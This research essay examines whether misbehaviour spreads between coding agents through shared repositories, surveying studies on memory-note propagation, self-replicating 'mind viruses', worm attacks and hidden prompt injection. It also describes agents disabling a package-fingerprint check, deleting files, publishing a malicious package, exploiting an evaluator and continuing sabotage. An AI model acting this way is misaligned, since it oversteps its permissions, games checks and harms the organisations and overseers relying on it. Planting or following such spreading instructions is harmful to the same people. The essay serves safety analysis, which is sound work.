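# Whether codebase-mediated spread between coding agents could cause correlated catastrophe

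## Coding agents, shared repositories and failures that happen together

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes code and runs commands over many steps with little human input. It usually works in a repository, which contains a project's files and a record of every change to them. Many agents can work in the same repository, and each reads the code and other files that earlier agents left there. Codebase-mediated spread happens when reading these leads an agent to behave as an earlier one did.

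Sharing a repository is mostly useful to coding agents. An agent that works out how to start the test server and writes down the answer saves the next agent from having to work it out. But a bad habit could spread the same way, and many agents might then fail at once. Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than independent failures would. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists shared codebases as one way harmful tendencies could pass between copies of a model, on purpose or by accident. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published that August, Anderson gives the example of an AI company's internal repository, where one bad feature could set off many agents together. The opportunities for this are growing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes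 in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents are taking on more tasks in shared codebases. Whether this could cause a catastrophe even if no agent tries to gain power depends a good deal on how agents and repositories work.

### What an agent does in a repository

Suppose a ferry company has a program that prints timetables. The program, its tests and a few text files are in one repository, and a manager asks an agent to add a new route.

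Before working on the code, the agent loads an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with guidance such as how to run the tests and which folders to leave alone. Agents treat these files as trusted context, and NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes that trust as a design choice. According to *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), such a file can influence what an agent prioritises, what it ignores and which actions it takes automatically. An agent may also follow an instruction that no developer has read. People reuse instruction files across repositories too, so a line written for one project can end up in others.

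The agent then reads the code it needs, makes an edit, runs the tests, reads the output and edits again. It does this on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. When the tests pass, it commits the work, recording a snapshot of the changes with a short message. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before merging it into the shared code. Few other agents are likely to see the new text before the merge, but every agent that starts from the main version afterwards has it.

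The number of agents that share a repository depends on how the company arranges its code. The ferry company could keep timetables, bookings and payroll in separate repositories, or it could use a monorepo, a single repository that holds most or all of an organisation's code. Agents on all three jobs would then share the same repository. The company might also release its date-handling code as a package, a piece of software that other projects install and build on. It would upload the package to a registry, a service from which developers and their tools download packages (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python). Outside projects could then depend on the ferry company's code, and the agents working on those projects may read it.

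### One shortcut, two agents

The ferry company uses an automated routine, called a build, to turn its code into a running program. As a safety check, the build compares each downloaded package with a fingerprint supplied by the publisher before using it, and stops if the two don't match.

An agent is updating a map component when the new file fails its fingerprint check. The publisher may have made a clerical error, or someone may have tampered with the file, but the agent doesn't find out which. It switches the check off, the build passes, and the task is finished. It then adds a line to AGENTS.md: "Fingerprint check is unreliable. Build with it off." A reviewer looks at forty changed lines about maps and one about the build, and accepts them all.

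The next morning, a second agent starts work on the booking system in the same monorepo. It loads the instruction file and builds with the check off. The booking folder has its own instruction file, so the agent copies the line into it to keep the two consistent. Nobody attacked the company, and neither agent had any aim beyond its assignment, but the company is now installing unverified software in two places. A third agent will find the practice documented in both files.

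Something like this has happened with lower stakes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems in mathematics. The source file of each successful submission went into a library that all the agents could read. One agent found an exploit in the system that evaluated submissions, and the exploit spread through the library and later through direct messages. A group of agents adopted it under competitive pressure after some early reluctance, while others reported it, also without outside prompting. However, the exploit was a way to cheat at mathematics, and the library was built for sharing work. A dangerous habit might spread much less readily through an ordinary repository.

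### Telling spread from its lookalikes

Suppose the ferry company discovers the check switched off in fifty places. It can't tell at a glance how that came about.

The agents may never have influenced one another. If all fifty are copies of one model and met the same failing check, they may have responded in the same way. Their failures would then have a common cause, which means that the agents fail alike because they share a model, tools or circumstances, with nothing passing between them.

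The fifty agents might instead have all read the same bad file. A human or agent wrote the bad instruction once, and every agent that loaded the file followed it without copying it anywhere. The number of agents affected can't exceed the number that read the file.

In agent-to-agent spread, agents that follow the line also write it into other files, where agents that never opened the original pick it up. The spread grows if the reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes, is above one, and dies out if it is below one. That number depends partly on the adoption rate, the probability that an agent that reads the harmful content takes it up and passes it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that ideas planted in one agent can spread through messages and memory files to a small team of agents on a shared coding project. They judged the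 risk real but currently limited.

Deleting the original line after two weeks would have a different effect in each of these histories. If the failures had a common cause, the deletion would change nothing, since no agent was relying on the line. If one bad file was responsible, new failures would stop that day. If the agents had been copying the line, the copies would keep causing failures, and the company would have to find every copy.

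Anderson draws a slightly different distinction. In agent-agent spread, agents pass misaligned ideas to each other, while in environment-agent spread, some feature of a shared environment misleads all the agents that encounter it. Spread through a codebase doesn't fit neatly into either category, because one agent influences another by changing the environment they share.

Evidence from real incidents is also mixed. During a security evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* recounts how the agents shared exploits across supposedly independent runs through code repositories and message boards. That looks like spread, and one agent's reasoning cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. But Anderson points out that an agent would probably not have found the message board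 unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. So some of the apparent spread may have come from an inclination the agents already shared, which the board made worse.

### Reckless misalignment

Reckless misalignment is a willingness to cause harm in narrow pursuit of a task, without aiming to gain power. The map agent is a small example. Anthropic assessed four much more serious ones, in which its models got into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests.

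In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model registered an account on PyPI and published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a real security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination with other agents. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to conduct a cyberattack.

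The classic worry about AI is instead about agents that seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the argument that highly capable agents with problematic objectives would have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans. This argument draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain behaviours tend to help an agent whatever its final goal. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* lists amassing resources and improving one's own capabilities among these behaviours. Such an agent has reasons to persist, hide and recruit that the map agent lacks once the build passes.

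The boundary is a bit blurry in practice. Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency because it needed a phone number to register an email address. This was a kind of resource-seeking, though the model sought only what it needed for the next step.

It isn't obvious whether a shortcut's lack of ambition makes it less likely to spread. Redwood Research puts a lot of weight on ambition. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to pass the goal on, since more agents would then be working towards it. An agent has no such reason to pass on a shortcut, which spreads only because agents write notes and other agents follow them. But a shortcut doesn't need to be hidden, because it looks like documentation, which is roughly what agents are supposed to produce.

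The booking agent would have left the check on in another repository, without that line in the instruction file. This resembles context-dependent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in certain situations or after certain inputs, so testing can miss it. But it may not count as misalignment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August 2026 definition, which covers computation by a model that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's document on how its models should behave). The definition doesn't cover honest mistakes. The map agent's behaviour arguably fits it, but the booking agent's arguably doesn't, because that agent followed the project's written practice. A large correlated failure could therefore consist mostly of honest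 mistakes that follow from one reckless act, and thezvi objects that the company's threat model leaves out incidental harm.

### The conditions for a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means many deaths, or damage across many organisations that nobody can repair within months. A ferry company losing a week of bookings would not qualify, nor would a thousand companies with broken builds if they were all running again by the end of the month.

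For codebase-mediated spread to produce an event of that size, five things have to hold:

1. Harmful content enters files that other agents read.
2. Agents that read the content adopt it.
3. It reaches many agents.
4. Those agents act on it before anyone corrects it.
5. The resulting harm is large and lasting.

The last condition involves an extra step, because fifty builds with the fingerprint check off do no damage unless someone also gets a tampered package into them during that time. Other shortcuts, such as deleting records to free up disk space, would do damage directly.

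The chance that a given bad line ends in catastrophe is the chance of the first condition multiplied by the chance of each later one, given that the earlier ones held. If each of the five chances were one in ten (an invented figure), the result would be one in 100,000. Even a chance that small could add up to a substantial risk if agents write many such lines in a year. But the outcomes aren't independent, since a safeguard that catches one version of a shortcut will probably catch its near-copies.

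The opposing argument is that the failure needs every condition to hold, and ordinary software practice already prevents at least one of them. Code review makes the first condition less likely. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated that humans review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for obvious security holes and for mismatches between what a change is meant to do and what it does. Either reviewer might well have flagged a map update that touches the fingerprint check.

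Limiting an agent's permissions addresses the third. If the booking agent has no permission to edit instruction files, it can't copy the line into one. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend least-privilege access, which means giving an agent only the files and services its job requires. Version control, which keeps the repository's history, addresses the fifth, because anyone with the right access can restore the files as they were before the bad line arrived.

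Anthropic's argument for these safeguards is that if a large piece of misalignment-relevant information spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one operator or researcher would probably come across it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company's August report extends this argument to harmful actions: a model that takes them will likely do so repeatedly, many of the attempts will be monitored, the monitors will likely catch at least one, and the company can then respond. Wide spread strengthens the argument because each additional copy gives someone another chance to notice.

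Much of the disagreement is about what reviewers could notice. Anthropic's April argument concerns unusual prompt elements and complex plans, and a one-line note about an unreliable check is neither. Detection can also be slow. According to thezvi, when Claude partly refused a piece of safety research, Anthropic learned of it three days later from a manual review of the notebook. Anderson finds the company's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable but thinks it underestimates very widespread correlated failures, and expects many of its arguments to fail as models become more capable. Correcting a file also may not undo its effects. The ferry company can restore its old AGENTS.md in seconds, but by then fifty builds may have installed something that no longer depends on the file.

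## How behaviour passes from one agent to the next through files

A harmful line in a repository does nothing until an agent loads it. For the ferry company's note about the fingerprint check to spread, one agent has to write it, and a later agent has to load it, act on it, and write the note, or something with the same effect, where others will read it. The cycle can break at any of these steps. Where it usually breaks depends on whether the note is in an instruction file, an ordinary document or the code itself.

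Researchers have tested parts of this cycle in a fair number of experiments since early 2026. Most of these experiments started with content deliberately made harmful or contagious, so their numbers don't apply directly to a careless note. They are more useful for finding the weak steps in the cycle.

### Files that agents load and files they have to find

Besides loading an instruction file, many agents keep a memory file, where they save notes in one session to read in the next. The next agent receives everything in these files, whether or not it is relevant to the task, but sees an ordinary document, such as a handover note, only if it opens that document.

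*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using pairs of sessions. In the first session, a model received a misaligned system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task), but the setup prevented it from acting on its goal yet. In the second, a fresh agent with a normal prompt worked on an unrelated task where it could take the harmful action.

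One of the 20 scenarios takes place in a repository. The first agent comes to see a team's wiki folder as a security risk that someone should delete, but it has no tool for deleting files, so it leaves a note in memory. The second agent, whose job is to commit some changes, notices the folder, follows the note and deletes the folder, which holds the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

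Across the ten models that the researchers could test fully, the second agent took the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt spelled out the goal. The figure was 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, so that agent had to work out the goal and think of leaving a note itself. With the explicit prompt, Claude Opus 5 completed the sequence in 21% of runs, compared with 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the first agent had a neutral prompt, the second agent never took the harmful action.

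Das and colleagues then removed the memory tool but let files persist between sessions. On a matched set of scenarios and models, success fell from 71% to 11%. The first agents still wrote the goal into a file in 74% of sessions, under names such as handover.md, but the second agents usually didn't find and open it. Keeping the memory tool and having a Claude model screen each note reduced success only to 34%. The screening model did worst on notes that resembled ordinary policies or lessons learned.

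So the same content can be several times more dangerous in a file that agents load automatically. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned their prompts for the version with memory and didn't retune them. But the ferry company's AGENTS.md clearly belongs with the memory files. An agent could also move an obscure document into the same group by adding a line to AGENTS.md that points to it.

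Notes can stay effective for a long time. The researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the writing of the note and the test, in ten combinations of model and scenario. In eight of these, the sessions in between added a lot of other material to the memory. In five of the eight, the last agent still took the harmful action nearly as often as when the researchers planted the note directly. In the other three, which had the most harmful goals, the effect faded. In one of those three, an intermediate agent recognised the note as malicious and wrote an alert into the memory, and the original note stopped working, which suggests that corrections can spread through files too.

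A model can also follow notes written by a different model, and may do so even if it rarely writes such notes itself. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol destroyed a colleague's branch in two of eight runs when another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol had written the note, and in all eight runs when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written it.

In this experiment, Das and colleagues didn't score the last step of the cycle, which is whether the second agent wrote the goal down for a third. They also made the first agents misaligned on purpose, so their rates don't measure how often agents write such notes unprompted. Agents do sometimes write them unprompted. Das and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI models put unauthorised instructions, including instructions to conceal mistakes, into the summaries they write to carry their work forward.

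### Code that agents imitate

A repository can influence agents without containing any instructions, because agents look at existing code to see how a project does things. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the nearby code. In 96 tasks, the agent had to write a new web service next to finished ones that it had no need to consult. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to fill in missing code and similar code existed elsewhere in the project. The share of secure results was 35.4 points lower when the similar code was insecure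 than when it was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. Instructions to follow the project's style widened the gap, and instructions to be careful narrowed it but did not close it. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, they found the bug in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately to explain the code, they cited similarly vulnerable code in the project in 76.5% of cases.

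Imitation takes one step fewer than passing on a practice through a written note. When an agent switches off a fingerprint check, the practice ends with that session unless the agent also records it. When an agent copies an insecure pattern, the code it writes is already another example for the next agent.

Sun and colleagues tested only one round, so it is still unknown whether such flaws would multiply over many. When they told agents to follow the existing style, the effect grew as they added neighbouring services, which suggests that it could build on itself. But agents mainly copied flaws relevant to their task, and unrelated flaws made little difference. Good examples spread in the same way as bad ones. Agents may therefore tend to write sound code in a repository that is mostly sound, and make a sloppy one worse.

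### One contagious idea in a team of six

None of the agents described so far had any reason to recruit others. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied "mind viruses", their term for ideas that do give agents a reason. An agent that adopts a mind virus changes its behaviour in ways that lead other agents to adopt it too.

In the coding scenario, six agents share a project for 30 turns each. Five of them take tasks from a queue, read and write files, run commands, message each other and keep memory files. The sixth has a system prompt that contains the idea and a drive to spread it. It can't access the files and can only send direct messages, so the idea has to enter the project through one of the other five.

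The researchers used four kinds of idea. Two were mostly benign: a deep concern for whales and a concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were the global dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. A language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote a pool of candidate prompts. The researchers measured how well each prompt spread, and the model used the scores to write the next batch. The researchers typically ran this process for nine generations.

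Near the end of a run, each ordinary agent was warned that its context (the text it was working from) was about to disappear, and given one more turn to save what mattered to it. A language model then graded the agent's memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the idea, counted as infection. This method misses agents that went along with the idea without recording it, but the warning may also have led some agents to write down more than they otherwise would have. Still, what an agent saves for a later session is close to what matters for spread through files.

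Benign ideas generally spread in all the models, though DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write the AI welfare idea to memory. The AI supremacy idea took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

The effects on the work could be large and odd. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that should have been writing ordinary utility code started a project to interpret whale calls. They planned to contact whale researchers but had no email. In a run with the AI supremacy idea, Gemini 3 Flash agents abandoned their tasks and put slogans in a start-up script so that the slogans would reappear. An agent also wrote a small program to paste the text at the top of every file in the folder. This is about the crudest form of codebase-mediated spread, and a human reviewer could hardly miss it. More dangerous actions were rare. In one of 20 trials,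 agents sent requests to the cloud system that hosted them.

The spread depended heavily on which agents could message each other. The first agent could message every other agent in the fully connected layout, but only one in the separate layout, and that one then had to persuade the rest. The idea usually failed to spread from that agent to the others. This may be partly because the researchers had evolved the prompts in the fully connected layout. But it also seems that a single persistent agent did much of the spreading in the connected team, and that the others were much less effective at passing the idea to each other.

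### Passing it on after the context is gone

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a simpler experiment to test whether an idea could survive many hops. Two agents, each with its own files, exchanged messages for ten turns. The researchers then checked whether the second agent had saved the idea in a form likely to make that agent spread it later. If so, they wiped the agent's context, leaving only its files, and had it meet a new agent. Some chains ran for ten hops.

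Each agent has an identity file, SOUL.md, whose text goes into its system prompt at the start of every session. The agent can also save content in other files in its workspace. Some of the content in these chains called for an action, ranging from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting files from a user's home directory. Agents passed such content on in 55% of meetings when they carried it in the identity file and in 17% when they carried it in other files.

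| Where the agent carried the content | Share of later carriers | Passed it on | Carrier failed to pass it on | Other agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, planted by the researchers | first agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, written by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other workspace files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

It is easy to misread these as the chances that an agent adopts what it reads in each kind of file. The receiving agent always got the content in a message. The 55% and 17% depend on where the sending agent had stored it, and most of the difference comes from senders that never properly tried. When an agent with the content in an ordinary file did try, the other agent took it up a little over half the time, compared with about 70% for content from an identity file. The problem was mostly forgetting, which fits the result from Das and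 colleagues that agents tend not to open the file in the first place. (An agent would have to meet about two others to replace itself at the higher rate, and about six at the lower one.)

The ideas also changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about the dominance of American technology had become, by the later hops, a message about the x86 and Linux systems the agents ran on. In another, a call for AI rights became a custom of treating each new mind as real, with no mention of rights. Agents kept infecting each other at about the same rate, but the ideas they passed on were milder than the originals. Part of the drift came from the default identity file. Agents often avoided overwriting it, so the new idea blended with the old instructions to be helpful. The rest came from agents paraphrasing the text. The evolutionary search eventually got around this by finding prompts that made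 agents copy the text word for word.

A practical shortcut may not have this problem. "Build with it off" loses little meaning when paraphrased, and an agent making two instruction files match will probably copy the line exactly.

The rates varied a good deal with circumstances. Idle agents were more susceptible than agents with a coding task, mainly because infected agents with work to do focused on it and did not pass the idea on. That protection might not help much in a repository, where the harmful note can be part of the work. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers presented the conversation as social media. On a mock social network, the researchers searched but found nothing that spread by persuasion alone.

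The most effective defence was a short warning in the identity file about self-spreading patterns of thought. It made the agents almost completely immune, and further evolution against the warning didn't get past it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its own file. Among agents without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the content even when the researchers put it in its own identity file. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding scenario, was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5.

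### What evolved content can't show

The content in these experiments was selected for how well it spread, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often agents would produce such contagious content by accident, or how well a typical bad habit would spread. The ferry company's note doesn't ask anyone to pass it on, so it ought to spread much less. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that a better search might find content that spreads more widely, so the rates aren't an upper limit either. They also tuned their prompts mostly for two susceptible models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

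Evolved content tends to be full of references to consciousness, resonance and protocols, and it usually includes explicit instructions to replicate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised this content as a worm and so rejected it. But a warning about self-spreading ideas would probably not make an agent doubt a plain note about an unreliable check. Das and colleagues similarly argue that an agent doesn't need to be persuaded to believe a memory note, because it treats the note as trusted information from earlier work.

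The most useful figure would be how often an agent that reads a careless but plausible line in an instruction file follows it and then writes it somewhere else, but none of these studies measured that. The 58% from Das and colleagues is perhaps the nearest figure for following the line, though it also depends on whether the first agent wrote the note at all. The available rates for writing it somewhere else all come from content that pushed agents to do so.

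### Exact copies, paraphrases and unnoticed signals

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the full cycle using a deliberate attack on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal agents that load their configuration files in every session. They counted an attempt as a success only if the content was saved in the agent's configuration, took effect after a restart and then went out to other agents. Across 2,250 trials on five models, 63% succeeded, with rates of 40% for Kimi-K2.5 and 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. These figures allow up to three attempts per trial, and the success rate on the first attempt alone was considerably lower.

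No agent removed the content once it was in the configuration file, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked. This is less encouraging than the finding by Das and colleagues that some agents eventually rejected the most harmful notes. However, the OpenClaw agents had far fewer chances to reject the content, with five restarts compared to 100 sessions in the Das study.

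Zhang and colleagues also found that some agents refused to carry out the harmful action but still passed the content on, so a safeguard that blocks the action won't necessarily stop the spread. In a repository, an agent might leave the fingerprint check on but still copy the line into a second instruction file while tidying up.

The study's chains of up to five hops lasted more than four hops on average when agents passed on a pointer to a fixed file or web page, but three when agents had to reproduce the text themselves. Paraphrasing also made the wording less authoritative, so a coordinator's directive ended up as a peer's suggestion. Repositories are unusually good at avoiding this loss because they keep exact text and every agent can read the same copy.

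Agents may also influence each other in ways that no reader would notice. In *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026), six agents talked in sequence, each one only to the next. The first was told to favour a particular three-digit number, such as 613, which in the small model Qwen2.5-7B is linked to a preference for lions. Afterwards, agents further along the chain named the lion as their favourite animal more often than before, although the researchers had excluded every conversation that mentioned lions. The effect weakened at each hop but was still present at the sixth agent. In a second test, numbers linked to wrong answers made later agents less truthful on a quiz about common misconceptions.

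If this worked through code, reviewers would have nothing suspicious to find. But the evidence is limited. Weckbecker and colleagues used messages rather than files, and the models were small and fairly old by 2026. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also shifted the agents' preferences, so the hidden link caused only part of the change. The links also differ between models, so a number that affects one may not affect another.

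### Text for agents that is already on GitHub

The evidence so far has come from experiments. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, instead studied what people and agents leave for each other on GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's public repositories. They searched 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments for text that the site doesn't display to human readers. An agent that reads the raw version still receives this text.

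The researchers found 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI agents, or about 16 per million items. Only 43 were attacks. Two thirds of the pieces came from projects coordinating their own agents, often through markers that an agent uses to claim a task, hand it over or record its progress. The rest restricted what agents could do or steered what they wrote. They also checked the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most popular repositories and found hidden text for agents in 107, including attacks in four.

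Hidden text for agents is therefore rare and mostly well meant. When Nakibly and Babo tried the 43 attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The coordination markers are probably more relevant to accidental spread. Their number grew fivefold in four months, and agents routinely act on them. In ten projects, 47 markers recorded an approval or a bypassed check. An agent that relies on one of these inherits a decision to skip a check, much as the booking agent did, and may have no way to tell whether the decision was sound. Anyone who can comment can forge such a marker.

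The survey doesn't count all the text that could carry bad habits between agents, because it excluded code and visible text, which is what an AGENTS.md file normally contains. The risk appears very uneven across repositories. Five repositories accounted for 39% of the findings in issues, pull requests and comments, while most of the 435 repositories with any such findings had just one.

### Whether agents carry on what others began

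UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has studied the related question of whether a model will continue misbehaviour already under way. In results from April 2026, it found no model that sabotaged AI safety research unprompted. It then gave models a history of reasoning and actions in which the sabotage had already begun. The institute said the results of this second test "warrant close attention".

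One difficulty with such tests is that the history is fabricated. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with 500 transcripts that place a model partway through a series of misaligned actions, apparently its own, which it should flag. A model that recognises the history as fake may flag the actions more readily than it would in a real case. Files in a repository might be a fairer test, since agents expect to read things they didn't write. An evaluation in preparation with UK AISI is meant to cover several routes of spread. Its preliminary results support the view that frontier models sometimes continue misaligned actions already under way, but include no figures for spread through files.

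## One repository read by many agents inside a company

In the experiments with chains of agents, a harmful idea had to survive every handover, and many didn't. In a monorepo, a harmful idea can spread without a chain. Once someone merges a harmful line into a file that every agent loads, all the organisation's agents receive it at the start of their next session, even if none of them would pass it on.

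### Reach without a chain

Suppose the ferry company has grown and now runs 2,000 agent sessions a day in its monorepo. The note about the fingerprint check is in the repository's top-level instruction file, which every agent loads, and one agent in ten follows the note. On the day after the merge, about 200 sessions build with the check off. If the note had started with a single agent and the number of new cases had doubled with each round of copying, reaching 200 sessions would have taken about seven rounds.

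The expected number of affected sessions is the number that load the file multiplied by the probability that an agent follows the line. It does not depend on the reproduction number. If no agent ever copied the line anywhere, the reproduction number would be zero, but the company would still have 200 bad builds by evening.

A shared file also changes the timing of failures. Suppose there is no note, and each of the 2,000 agents has an independent one-in-1,000 chance each day of switching the check off. The company gets about two bad builds a day and will practically never get 200. Now suppose that agents never switch the check off on their own, but once every hundred days someone merges a bad line, and one agent in ten follows it until a developer removes it the next morning. The average is still two bad builds a day, but they arrive 200 at a time, and a company that judged its risk by the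 average would be badly prepared.

Most files reach far fewer agents than this. An agent working on payroll has no reason to open the map code, and a session already running keeps the version it started from until it updates. Only a few files reach the whole organisation, mainly the top-level instruction file and shared code that agents across the company call or imitate. This is somewhat reassuring, because a company can guard a few files more closely than millions.

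Two Google engineers, Potvin and Levenberg, reported in 2016 that more than 25,000 developers shared Google's monorepo, which held about two billion lines of code. On a typical working day, people made about 16,000 changes and automated systems made another 24,000. Those systems mostly followed fixed rules, so a careless note in a text file would not have changed what they did.

A bad line in a shared codebase could change what a coding agent does, and agents now write much of the code at AI companies. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published that April, says that the reviewed code in its shared codebases includes the large majority of the nontrivial code behind the company's model development and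 infrastructure, but only some of its research code. The agents that maintain the training systems might therefore all see a bad line there, while an agent running a one-off experiment might never see it.

### Misalignment that begins after testing

Companies mostly look for misalignment before they deploy a model. Redwood Research argues that a model could pass those tests honestly and still become misaligned later, for example when it gets a very ambitious real-world task and has access to a lot of computing power. One misaligned instance might not matter much, but if other instances read what it leaves in the repository and adopt the same behaviour, behaviour that was rare in testing could become common in deployment.

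Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers. In deceptive alignment, a more familiar worry, a model hides bad goals throughout training and testing and acts on them afterwards. That takes considerable skill, because the model has to get past most of the audits. If the bad goals arise only after deployment, the model has nothing to hide during the audits, so a less capable model might also end up consistently working against its developers.

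For example, xAI's chatbot Grok went through a period of often calling itself MechaHitler on the social network X. The trait spread through the internet, apparently without any instance planning it, though it was very conspicuous. Instances might likewise continue a bad tendency they find in a codebase. Redwood Research suspects that some of this could happen through signals too subtle for a reader to spot, like the number associations in the lion experiment. However, it expects that any serious misbehaviour this caused in current models would be noticeable.

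Anderson considers a failure that starts in the shared environment rather than with a first bad agent. Some feature of an AI company's monorepo, such as a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, a subtle association, or a very catchy idea, could make all the agents that read it misbehave at once. Anderson calls this a "sudden turn". There might be no gradual spread beforehand for anyone to notice.

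This matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. A safety case might rely on evidence that current models don't pursue a hidden goal consistently across different situations. Even if that evidence is correct, a sudden turn could still happen, because the agents would only need to react the same way to one file. Anderson considers such failures less risky than a group of agents scheming together. How closely the failures would correlate, between copies of one model and between different models, depends on their cause, and there are many possible causes.

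### What remains if the agents are only reckless

Both arguments depend on ambition at important points. Redwood Research expects spread mainly because an agent with a large, long-term goal gains by recruiting others to it. Anderson expects groups of rogue agents to become more ambitious over time, because agents with ambitious goals need more help and so recruit more, and because any attempt to clear out such groups will tend to leave the most persistent ones. The worst outcomes Anderson imagines for a monorepo are a sudden takeover attempt by all the agents working in it and coordinated sabotage that adds to later alignment risks, neither of which would help a reckless agent that is only trying to get its build to pass.

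A line in the top-level instruction file reaches the same 2,000 sessions whatever its writer intended. Agents can also spread code by imitation without meaning to. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the agents that copied insecure code from their neighbours were only trying to finish their tasks.

The effect on recruitment is less clear. Anderson observes that the OpenAI agents mainly sought each other out after getting stuck, and agents can get stuck on small tasks as well as large ones. So reckless agents might sometimes recruit too.

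A scheming agent can wait until it is unlikely to be caught. Redwood Research points out that an agent whose goals end with the current task can't wait, and so may be more willing to risk getting caught. Reckless failures should therefore be easier to see early, which gives a company some warning if it takes the early cases seriously. But the company may not recognize a shortcut as a failure if it looks like ordinary work.

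The harm would probably also be less directed. Two hundred reckless agents on 200 unrelated tasks could all make the same mistake, but nobody would be combining the results. The damage would depend on how bad that mistake is when many agents make it together. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview occasionally ignores instructions and common-sense norms to get around technical obstacles, even where the side effects could be damaging. The company had no evidence of a hidden goal behind this. So the reckless tendency already exists, but it is uncertain whether a shared file could make many agents act on it in the same week.

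### Channels that people can read

In the same April document, Anthropic considered a Claude agent that comes across something that makes it misaligned and then tries to win over other sessions. The agent could edit and push code, send internal messages, or ask a user to post something on its behalf. Anthropic monitors all of these text channels, either with automated systems or less formally through its employees. The agent could try writing in cipher, but Anthropic saw no sign of encoded reasoning in the model's training, and recent models often struggle to invent complex ciphers that a monitor can't decode. Anthropic therefore expected that somebody would notice if the misalignment spread to hundreds of instances over a few days.

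Anthropic adds that the first attempt would probably fail in a way that people could detect. The message might spread too little to do harm but still be visible enough for someone to find, or it might spread but cause obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic limits this argument to attacks that take days and to damage that it can recover from.

Redwood Research largely agrees about Mythos Preview, because that model isn't good at making long plans and carrying them out undetected. It expects that limitation to disappear soon. It also criticizes Anthropic's overall risk assessment for never referring back to the analysis, and recommends treating spread during deployment as a separate risk pathway. Anthropic could cite its earlier models as evidence if none of them had spread misalignment, but that evidence would become less informative as models became more capable, because Redwood Research expects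 greater capability to make such spread possible.

A bad line in a monorepo's instruction file can reach hundreds of sessions within hours of being merged, while information passed between sessions by message might take days. The line has to get through review first, and afterwards it is visible, with a record of who added it. But anyone who spots it after the merge will already have its effects to deal with.

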